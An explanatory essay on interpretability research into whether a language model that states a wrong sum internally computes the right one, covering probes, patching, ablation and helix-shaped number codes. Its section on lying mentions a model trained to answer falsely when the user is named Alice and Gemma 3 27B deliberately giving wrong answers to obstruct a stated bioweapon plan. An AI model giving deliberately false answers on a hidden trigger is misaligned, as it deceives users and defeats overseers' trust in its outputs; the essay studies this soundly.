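# Does a language model that states a wrong number hold the right one? Evidence from arithmetic circuits

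## Why arithmetic, and how researchers look inside a transformer

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue text piece by piece. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A transformer's procedure for adding two numbers is therefore a product of training, stored in billions of numerical weights, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations as well as its outputs. Addition and multiplication are among its best-studied subjects, and the results provide evidence on whether a model that gives a wrong number had the right one inside it.

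Suppose a model receives the text 36+59= and states 85. (This case is invented. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024 that researchers have examined on this exact sum, states 95.) The true value is 95, regardless of sources or wording, but the wrong answer doesn't show what happened inside the model. The network may have computed 95 before a later step changed the result, or it may have arrived at "eighty-something" and "ends in 5" without ever having 95. A person who adds 6 and 9, writes the 5 and forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, but that resemblance is not evidence about the model's mechanism.

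A researcher who suspects that a model held the right answer despite stating a wrong one usually has to establish both what the right answer is and whether the model held it. In arithmetic the right answer is easy to establish, but the researcher still has to show that the model held it, because 95 follows from the question whether or not the model worked it out on this occasion.

Another advantage of sums is that a researcher can test every one in a given range. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charted exactly when each internal unit they studied was active. From ordinary text samples, they had thought one unit represented sums ending in 5, but the chart showed that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Few other subjects allow such a check. Asking the model how it got its answer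 is no substitute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It described the school method of carrying the 1, but the computation they had traced inside it ran a rough estimate and a last-digit calculation in parallel.

A model may answer 85 to 36+59 for three different reasons. The answer may be a slip, meaning that the computation failed and nobody had trained, told or rewarded the model to give a wrong answer. The model may have learned the answer in training, because the data paired 36+59 with 85 often enough or because a developer rewarded that reply. Or it may be following an instruction or playing a role, as when a user asks it to play a pupil who forgets to carry. The instruction can also be implicit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses prompts such as 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=, and current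 models pick up the pattern and add one to the last sum as well. A model that answers 7 there has not miscalculated in the ordinary sense. Whether the true value exists somewhere inside the network could depend on the source of the wrong answer.

### One pass through the model

Software first splits a transformer's input text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, digits or whole numbers. In a model with a token for every short number, 36+59= becomes four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The software then turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. This list, called an activation, goes through a stack of layers.

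A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it scores the earlier ones for relevance and copies over a weighted mix of what they contain. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms one token's activation without looking at any other token. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does this:

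h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The activation after the last layer is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers added, so researchers can sensibly ask what a particular part contributed.

The next token depends on the activation at the last token, the equals sign. Attention has to carry information about 36 and 59 to that position, in whatever code the model uses for numbers (a helix, in several models). An output matrix then turns the final activation into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model usually picks the token with the highest score. In the running example, the stated answer shows only that 85 scored higher than 95. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates how little a stated answer can reveal. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, and let the two logits be 0 and Z − 2. The first logit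 is always higher, so the model always answers "0", but anyone who reads the second logit can work out Z.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied how GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, computes sums across its 44 layers. They used early decoding, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at every layer instead of only the last. For sums with results up to 520, number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9. Attention added information about the operands in the middle layers and about the plus sign at layer 37. The correct sum became more probable around layers 35 to 40 but jumped to high probability only in the last layer. For smaller sums, the size of 36+59, the correct token appeared earlier, from about layer 26, and consistently ranked first from around layers 32 to 34.

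Each operand was the top reading in fewer than half of the sums, and in 64% of the cases where one was, the other was not. Addition requires both operands, so the other must have been present in a form that early decoding does not pick up. A number's absence from such a reading is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models and early versions of Llama give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for each number of one to three digits. The choice affects accuracy. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added much more accurately when commas made the tokenizer group digits from the right.

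The output side matters more for anyone looking inside a model, as Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modular Arithmetic*. Llama 3 has to produce 95 in one pass. A digit-by-digit model such as Gemma 2 needs only the 9 and can leave the 5 for the next pass. If such a model answers 85, it made its mistake at the 8, before writing the units digit, and the 5 is correct. When Gemma 2 9B was about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, Baeumel and colleagues found many neurons sensitive to the hundreds column, a smaller and short-lived group for the tens, and none for the units. A researcher who searched there for the complete sum would probably not find it, even when the model goes on to answer correctly.

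Models like these rarely get easy sums wrong. On three-digit additions without carries, Llama 3 8B scored 100% and Gemma 2 9B scored 98.5%. So 36+59 serves here as an example in place of the longer sums and products on which models make errors often enough to study.

Everything described so far happens within a single pass. Current leading models usually write out intermediate steps, or hand the sum to a calculator or code. Single passes still matter when a model writes out steps, because each written digit comes from one. But the evidence from arithmetic circuits is about single passes, mostly in small and mid-sized open models answering without written working, so it does not automatically apply to a frontier model that writes out its working before answering.

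### Four tools

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a quantity out of activations. To look for the sum, the researcher records the activation at the equals sign for thousands of additions, labels each with its true sum, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the sum is decodable. This is informative because activations can contain information that the output does not. For example, *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer when the model had hallucinated a wrong one. But Barez and colleagues argue that a probe alone cannot show that the model uses the quantity, and that a failed probe does not show that the quantity is absent.

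Probes can mislead in arithmetic because the activation at the equals sign contains information about both operands. The operands determine the sum, so a sufficiently powerful probe could do the addition itself, and researchers could wrongly credit the model with the result. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to compare the probe with one trained on a control task, where success can only reflect the probe's own learning. Researchers do not agree on how simple a probe should be.

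**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses a given activation to produce its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and sees how the output changes. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the saved activations came from 261+512=773, and the second prompt was 347+231=578. Copying only the neurons linked to the units digit should change the second answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed as intended in 51% of 200 such pairs. This is causal evidence that a probe can't give, though other parts of the model clearly matter too.

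Patching an activation from a run that works into one that does not shows whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the reverse direction shows whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone will not restore the behaviour, even though A is necessary. If either is enough, the behaviour survives damage to A alone, even though A is sufficient. Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so it cannot detect whatever they have in common.

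Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot determine whether a part's effect would stay the same if something upstream changed. For example, if patching one part moves the gap between the logits for 95 and 85 by 0.5, the same patch might have a different effect after an upstream change. Let a and b be the outputs of two sites, where a feeds b by the rule b = ma + c and a₀ is the normal value of a. Adding a term proportional to (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) to any proposed mechanism produces a second mechanism that agrees with the first on every single-site experiment but differs once both sites change. Patching the first site lets b follow its rule, so the second factor is zero. Patching the second leaves a at a₀, so the first factor is zero. The difference may be small in practice. On one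 well-known connection in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream part altered the downstream effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. It may not be as small in an arithmetic circuit (the set of parts and connections that together carry out a calculation) when the model is making an error.

**Ablation** deletes an activation instead of copying it. The researcher replaces the activation with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks how the model's behaviour changes. If the model stops adding correctly, the part mattered, but it need not have contained the sum. Removing a part that recognises the prompt as an addition problem would also ruin the answer. A null result is ambiguous too, because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore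 recommends combining methods. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and both effects should hold on prompts not used in the discovery.

An **attribution graph** is a diagram showing, for one prompt, which internal features contributed to which others and to the output. Single neurons make poor nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs with up to 30 million units, called features, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. By fixing attention at its values from the real run and adding a correction for the substitute's errors, they could calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one.

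The graph describes the substitute model, so findings from it need to be tested in the real one. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" on 36+59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Lindsey and colleagues use these graphs to generate hypotheses, and report that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

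By default, the graph includes only active features, so it can miss the cause of a wrong answer. If a model states 85 because a feature that normally helps deliver the carry was inactive, the graph for that prompt will not show that feature. The researcher would have to find it by comparing the prompt with a similar sum that the model got right.

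## What it means to hold a result that is not stated

Suppose again that a model answers 85 when asked for 36+59, and a researcher reports that it "had 95 inside". This could mean that 95 can be derived from the activations, that part of the network computed 95, or that the model used a 95 to produce its 85. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first is far easier to establish than the last.

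### Five grades

The possibilities fall into five grades, from the weakest to the strongest. In every case the stated answer is 85.

1. Only the operands are present. The activation at the equals sign contains 36 and 59, but nothing in the network has combined them.
2. Parts of the result are present. The activation contains "ends in 5" or "about 90", perhaps both, but not 95.
3. The whole value is decodable. A probe can read 95 from the activation, however it got there.
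4. The model's own mechanism produced the whole value. Some part of the network took in 36 and 59 and put out 95, by calculating it or by recalling a memorised sum.
5. The model uses that value further on. A later part of the network takes the 95 as its input, for instance to subtract 10 and arrive at 85.

A model that represents the operands does not necessarily represent any part of the result. If a developer trained a model to answer 85 to every addition problem, it might still represent 36 and 59 at the equals sign in "36 + 59 =". Those two numbers determine their sum, but they also determine their product, and we would not conclude that the model had computed 2,124.

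A model that holds correct parts of an answer may not hold the whole answer. Suppose the correct sum is 95, and one pathway gives the last digit, 5, while another gives a range. If the range is 88 to 97, only 95 fits both parts, so together they determine the answer. If the range is 80 to 99, 85 fits too, and a model with two correct parts can still state 85. Even with the narrower range, the model need not combine the parts before the output. Each pathway could raise the logits of all the tokens that fit its part, and 95 would get the highest logit because both pathways raise it. A model might therefore state the correct sum without holding the whole sum at any earlier layer.

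A whole value can also be decodable without the model having produced it. If the prompt says that a pupil wrote 36+59=95 and then repeats 36+59=, attention may simply copy the pupil's answer to the last token, where a probe will find it. (The probe may also have done the addition itself.)

Finally, a model can compute 95 internally without using it to produce its answer. For example, a model could be trained to answer 85 whenever the user is called Alice. Its adding mechanism may still arrive at 95, while the name triggers a stored answer of 85 that gets a higher logit. One way to check is to change the internal 95 to 96. If the answer changes to 86, the model is using the sum to produce its answer. If the answer stays at 85, the model probably isn't using the sum, although the internal 95 may still have raised the logit of the token "95".

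The grades do not always build on one another. A model can retrieve 95 from a memorised sum without separately representing that the answer ends in 5, and it can use a sum it never produced if the prompt gives the sum and asks for ten less.

### Three devices that get 36 + 59 wrong

Suppose a calculator's register holds 95, but the lower-left bar of the display's tens digit is always lit. This turns the 9 into an 8, so the display shows 85. The calculator reaches grade 4 because its adder worked. It arguably reaches grade 5 as well, because the display takes its input from the register and would show 84 if the register held 94. The user can also recover the hidden number by subtracting 70. The display then correctly shows 25, because a 2 uses that bar anyway, and the user can infer that the register held 95.

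The calculator resembles a model that adds correctly and then alters the total. The cause might be a fault in a late layer or an instruction to give ten less than the right answer. In both cases, the model computes the true value, and the false answer depends on it.

A slide rule has two scales that slide against each other. The usual kind has logarithmic scales and multiplies, but one with evenly spaced scales adds. To add 36 and 59, the user sets the zero of one scale against 36 on the other, then reads the number opposite 59 on the first. The answer is 95, but the user might read 94 or 96. This is grade 2, the rough size without the exact number. It resembles a model that never held 95 and made a mistake because its estimate was too coarse to decide between 85 and 95.

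A well-made slide rule, however, is lined up at 95, and the imprecision comes from reading it. The same could be true of a network that codes numbers as positions on a line. Its later layers can use the code only as precisely as they can distinguish neighbouring positions, so a more sensitive probe could extract an exact sum from an activation that gives the rest of the model only "about 95".

The third device is a printed addition table in which the typesetter has put 85 where row 36 meets column 59. The table has the operands as labels, but the entry contains no trace of the correct sum, 95. A reader could correct it from its neighbours, 94 and 96, but the reader would then be supplying the arithmetic. The table resembles a model that has memorised a wrong answer.

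*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an extreme version, a model that consists only of a huge store of ready-made responses. Some of these responses might look like strategic deception from the outside. But a classifier that uses the model's internals could not predict which other responses were lies, because the stored lies presumably have no distinguishing pattern in common. An outsider could identify the false responses only by other means, such as knowing the right answers.

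Unlike the table, which has only entries, a real network that has memorised one false sum may also have a working adding mechanism. That mechanism may still run on 36+59, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### When an activation represents a sum

The grades describe what is in the network and where it came from, but they don't settle when an activation *represents* 95 in a sense that would help explain what the model does. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests. Applied to addition, they require that the activations carry information about the sum, that the model use that information to add, and that it be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the sum.

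Information has a standard measure. Write Z for the sum and h for the activation:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the sum before observing the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss is an upper bound on H(Z | h), so subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the sum. If both operands are drawn uniformly from 0 to 99, the sum has about 7.4 bits of uncertainty, and learning its last digit removes 3.3 of them. An activation that encodes only "ends in 5" therefore carries less than half of the information needed to identify the sum.

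But the operands alone remove all 7.4 bits of uncertainty about the sum, so a model can meet the information condition by representing the operands without adding them.

The use condition is more demanding. Its test is a selective ablation, which reduces only the information about the sum and should make the output worse in the expected way, with the model spreading its probability over several numbers. If the model starts writing words instead, the ablation has probably damaged something else. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation, Harding measures the loss of information with every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, such as probes that are linear or no larger than necessary.

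This test is harder to apply to arithmetic than to grammar, which supplies most of Harding's examples. A researcher can't delete all information about the sum while keeping the operands that determine it. The test therefore makes sense only if the later layers read a finished sum and could not easily add the operands themselves. That assumption about the particular model needs its own evidence.

Misrepresentation matters most for wrong answers. An older tradition ties representation to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that in Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry only true information. On that view, no activation could carry the information that 36+59 is 85. Harding's condition allows for error. An activation misrepresents the sum if the later layers read it as 85 and correcting it to 95 would improve the answer.

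This separates two failures that produce the same wrong answer. In the first, the activation that encodes the sum already has the wrong value, 85 instead of 95, and correcting it corrects the output. In the second, the activation encodes 95 and something later goes wrong, as in the calculator. Someone studying wrong sums needs this distinction whether or not it belongs in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation does not need to include misrepresentation, which may be right for a general theory.

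Two of Harding's warnings apply to claims about a single sum. The first is that a single activation carries no information in the technical sense. It is informative only as part of a pattern across many inputs, together with a way of decoding that pattern. A claim that the model held 95 on this prompt therefore always depends on how it handles other sums. The second is that patching in an activation from another prompt shows what happens when a component represents the sum as it did on that prompt. This is the same as representing the sum correctly only if the representation on the other prompt was correct.

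None of the three conditions depends on where a value came from. If a model copies 95 from the pupil's line in the prompt and then uses it, the activation can represent 95 even though the model hasn't added anything. Representation therefore doesn't establish grade 4, which requires evidence about how the model got from the operands to the sum.

### Computing 95 and believing it

One objection is that a number in an activation is not yet a belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws distinctions that make this objection precise. It separates the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the network, from its content, what it stands for. Here the vehicle might be a position on a helix and the content the number 95. But a number can't be true or false the way a proposition such as "36+59 equals 95" can. A system can also take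 different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing it or intending to make it true. Finding the code for 95 therefore doesn't show whether the model represents the proposition, or what attitude it takes to it.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe what more a model would need to have a belief. They look for an internal tag that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They propose four requirements, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

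Accuracy means that the marks are mostly right on claims the model should be expected to get right, such as easy sums. Coherence means that the marks are consistent with each other. A model that marks "36+59=95" as true should also mark "59+36=95" and the sum written out in words as true, and "36+59 is not 95" as false. Coherence is hard to achieve. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. On a set of common facts, their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the statements included negations.

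A sum code plainly fails the third requirement, uniformity, which is that the same representation should work across subjects. The example given of a failure is a representation that works for relations between numbers but not for the locations of cities. A helix that codes sums likewise contains no information about cities. To pass, the model would have to mark "36+59=95" as true in the same way that it marks "Paris is in France".

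The last requirement, use, is that the mark guides the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a customer who wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If pushing the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one, that is evidence of use. Showing that an internal 95 influences the next token is a much narrower result.

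The objection is correct that a 95 in the activations does not amount to a belief that the sum is 95. But a system can compute 95 without believing anything, as a calculator does. To say that the network computed 95 is to say that it turned codes for the operands into a code for their sum, and that it does this across a range of sums. Harding's conditions suit this claim because they concern only what components of a system represent, not the system as a whole. The claim supports "the network produced the right number" but not "the model knew better".

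Belief should also not be treated as a sixth grade above the other five. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, as Herrmann and Levinstein say, and many theories of belief require no internal representation. Smith and colleagues, for example, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does. Suppose a model answers 95 to a hundred rewordings of the question, uses 95 when it fills in an invoice, and then states 85 once. On their view, one could reasonably say that it believes the sum is 95, even if no 95 arose anywhere in the network when it stated 85.

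### What a lie would add

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false, so a speaker who tries to mislead but accidentally tells the truth is still lying. A speaker who sincerely gets a sum wrong is not lying, because they believe their answer.

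No grade is enough to meet these conditions. The broken calculator is the clearest case. It produces 95 and derives 85 from it, but it doesn't lie. A language model that a user asks to play a pupil who forgets to carry might also work out 95, subtract the lost ten and state 85. The user isn't misled, and the model has no evident aim of misleading anyone. On the traditional definition, acting and fiction without such an aim are not lies.

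*Lying and Deception* reports that some philosophers reject the fourth condition and hold that lying does not require an intention to deceive. That would remove one obstacle, but the speaker must still believe the statement is false. Williams and colleagues point out that it is controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions, or can make assertions.

Training a model to answer falsely doesn't settle the matter either. Smith and colleagues mention a model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. They think the model is more likely carrying out a trained response than trying to make Alice believe something. They also suggest that such training may change which answer counts as right for the model. If it has in effect learned that sums from Alice call for ten less than the total, then 85 is the correct answer to 36+59 as the model now treats the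 question. An internal 95 would be an intermediate step, as it would be in (36+59)−10.

An intention is also hard to infer from a sum alone. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two can often guess the third. But a model that only produces text takes no separate action to compare with what it states, and its desires, if it has any, are unknown. A longer reply sometimes gives more evidence. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, in a prompt where the user announced plans for a biological weapon and demanded a one-letter answer. The model often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was trying to obstruct the plan. An observer who saw only the letter might have called it deception, but a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain what it was doing.

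A speaker can also lie while holding only part of the result. Someone who knows only that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5 knows that 84 is the wrong answer to 36+59, and can lie by giving it without having worked out 95.

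## How language models represent numbers

How a model's activations represent numbers determines whether it can hold 95 or only parts of it. Training does not specify which of an activation's thousands of coordinates should represent quantities. Researchers have found that numbers lie partly along a line and partly on circles, often both in the same activation. Most of this work uses open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and numbers that fit into one or a few tokens.

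### The line

In the simplest code, activations shift steadily in one direction as numbers get larger, so a weighted sum of the coordinates gives the value. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for such a direction by giving LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B sums of numbers with two to ten digits. At each layer they fitted a probe of the form

log₂ x ≈ w · h + c

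where h is the activation, w a list of weights and c a constant. They used the logarithm because the numbers ranged from tens to billions. The probe's readings tracked the true values closely, but at every layer fewer than half came within 1% of the right number. For an operand like 5,678, 1% is about 57. The line therefore gives a number's rough size, at least as far as a probe of this kind can read it.

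The model seems to use the direction. When Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's activations along it during four-digit additions, the stated sum increased in up to 73% of cases. The test was loose because any larger answer counted as a success.

Numbers may also be unevenly spaced on the line. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the gap between consecutive numbers shrinks as the numbers grow, and that some linear probes hide this because they are fitted to match the values. If the spacing were fully logarithmic, 95 and 96 would be less than half as far apart as 36 and 37, and so easier to confuse. Other researchers have found that a linear scale fits better. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the two findings are compatible, which makes sense because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight.

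How well a probe can read the line also depends on the text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe on Mistral 7B explained over 99.8% of the variation in log-magnitude on a test set that mixed decimal and scientific notation. Its median error on numbers in real scientific papers was 19%.

### Circles for digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For example, 132+238+324+139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. With four to eight operands, about 80% of errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. A model that represented numbers only as noisy positions on a line should instead make errors close to the true value.

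This suggested that the model codes each digit separately. Levy and Geva trained probes to place each digit t on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Consecutive digits are 36° apart on a circle, and 9 is next to 0. In the number 36, the tens digit is at 108° and the units digit is at 216°. In 59, they are at 180° and 324°.

On numbers held out from their training, the probes got all the digits right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was below about 20% for probes in most other number bases, and below 1% for a probe that placed the whole number on a single circle. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama's tokenizer gives every number up to 999 a single token, while Mistral's splits numbers into digits.

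To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as 375+0= and moved its representation of one digit to the opposite side of the circle, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half of the answers came close. The same kind of edit along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently matter, but the edit may often have failed because the model also encodes the number in another way, or because some of the information had already moved elsewhere in the model.

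Digit circles tolerate noise better than a line does. On a line, an error of 1% can turn 120 into 121. On a digit circle, the angle has to be off by more than 18°, or 5% of a full turn, before the nearest digit changes.

### The helix

A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase: the height gives the size and the angle gives the position within a repeating cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the code for a number a with one line and four circles:

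B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10, 100

T is the period, the distance after which the circle repeats. There is one cosine and one sine for each period, so B(a) has nine entries. A fitted matrix then spreads these nine entries over the model's thousands of coordinates. For 36, they are

B(36) ≈ [36, 1, 0, 0.31, 0.95, −0.81, −0.59, −0.64, 0.77]

It is easier to think in angles. The angle on each circle is 360° × a/T, minus any full turns.

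| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | What the angle gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | even or odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | remainder after dividing by 5 (1 and 4) |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | last digit (6 and 9) |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | position within the hundred (36 and 59) |

On Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, the angle is 108° for every number from 30 to 39, whereas the period-100 angle moves by 3.6° with each number. In principle the period-100 circle alone identifies any number from 0 to 99, but only if later layers can distinguish angles 3.6° apart. An error of 10° on this circle shifts the number by about three. The same error on the period-10 circle doesn't change the digit, because neighbouring digits are 36° apart. Together, the two circles can identify 36 even with such errors, since the period-100 circle places it somewhere in the thirties and the period-10 circle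 gives its last digit.

The effect of a misreading depends on which circle is misread. If the model reads the period-10 angle of 36 one step too far, at 252°, the last digit becomes 7. The shorter circles conflict with that reading, because they encode that the number is even and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and only numbers ending in 6 fit both. Whether this corrects the error depends on how strongly the later layers rely on each circle. If the model instead reads the period-100 angle 36° too far, the number becomes 46. The shorter circles don't conflict with this reading, because 46 has the same angles on them as 36. Only the line could reveal the error, and only if the model can read it to within about five.

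Numbers that differ by a multiple of 100, such as 36 and 136, also have the same angle on each of the four circles, so only their positions on the line distinguish them.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal representation of 14 into an ordinary addition prompt, the probability of the answer 14 rose, but so did that of 114. They suggest that the copied representation lacked a hundreds digit because month calculations never require one.

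### Why these periods

The periods come from a Fourier transform, a standard method for finding regular cycles in data. Take one coordinate of the activation and record its value for every number from 0 to 359. Multiply these values by a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and add up the products. If the coordinate also rises and falls every ten numbers, the products reinforce each other and the total is large. If it has some other rhythm, they mostly cancel. In symbols, with e(n) for the activation of the number n and N for how many numbers there are,

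F(T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi n/T)

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the method detects a cycle wherever it starts. Repeating this for every coordinate and many periods in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, shows that periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out. Kantamneni and Tegmark also included a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10 and not only because of what they found in the model.

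Base 10 also explains why the short periods are useful. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands, so a model that predicts numbers in text benefits from a code that groups 6, 36 and 136 together. Since 10 is 2 × 5, a number's last digit is determined by its parity and its remainder after dividing by 5. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested the role of the base by training models on addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes could read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 perfectly in base 10, and they could read remainders for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. No such pattern emerged in base 16, which does not split into smaller factors that share no divisor above 1.

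A Fourier peak does not show that a model can tell the digits apart. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including old word embeddings. The peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers. Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on the LSTM, although the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10. Such a peak means only that numbers with different last digits, such as 6 and 7, have different average positions. If the numbers scatter widely enough around those averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them.

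The digits are readable because of how numbers appear alongside words and other numbers. Swapping number sequences between texts broke the link between numbers and their context, and the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, though the peaks remained.

Circles can likewise arise from text statistics alone. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months occur together depends on how far apart they are in the year. They also prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such data arrange the months in a circle. Llama has a circle of months too, but Feucht and colleagues did not find it at the point where the model adds 6 and 8. The model uses the same base-10 circles there as it does for ordinary sums. Finding a regular shape in the activations therefore doesn't show that the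 model calculates with it.

### How precise the codes are, and how widely models share them

The low accuracy of linear probes once suggested that models represent numbers only roughly. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, showed that much of the imprecision lay in the probes. They studied number embeddings, the lists of coordinates that represent number tokens before the first layer, in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Their probe, which assumes that the coordinates follow waves, identified numbers it had not seen in training from among all integers from 0 to 999, with close to perfect accuracy in most models. It scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so the probe was not producing the numbers by itself.

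In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the wave pattern of the others, and the error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Some errors may therefore begin with a poorly encoded operand, before the model adds anything. But this can't be the usual explanation, because in the 3-billion-parameter Llama only about 1% of addition errors involved a misread operand, compared with 41% in OLMo 2 13B.

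Precise embeddings establish only the first of the five grades, that the model has 36 and 59.

Models from different developers represent numbers in much the same way. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models and found that the 63 strongest Fourier frequencies were the same in all of them. Within a model, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. But probes trained on bare sums did not work well on numbers in ordinary sentences, so results from bare sums may not hold for ordinary text.

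OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern, and the wave-based probe, the best available, reads them poorly. The model still gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently add well with an encoding that this probe reads poorly. Štefánik and colleagues' finding of universal agreement doesn't cover OLMo 2 32B because they left out models above 30 billion parameters.

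The helix model may also need refining. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate shapes for the number representations at the equals sign in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Every comparison with a clear winner favoured either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles of different periods.

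Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belonged to the quantity they were probing for. In 23×17=391, the final 1 follows from 3×7=21, so a circle for the answer's last digit might reflect the code for 21. They removed related quantities like this from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape got stronger or weaker. It got weaker in 81% of 1,330 tests, including every test of an answer digit or a carry. Shapes that depended on other quantities in this way affected the output about as often as the rest, so they are not just by-products. But a probe that finds a circle for the answer's last digit has not necessarily found a separate code for that digit. The tests covered only problems that the models answered correctly, so the results could differ for wrong answers.

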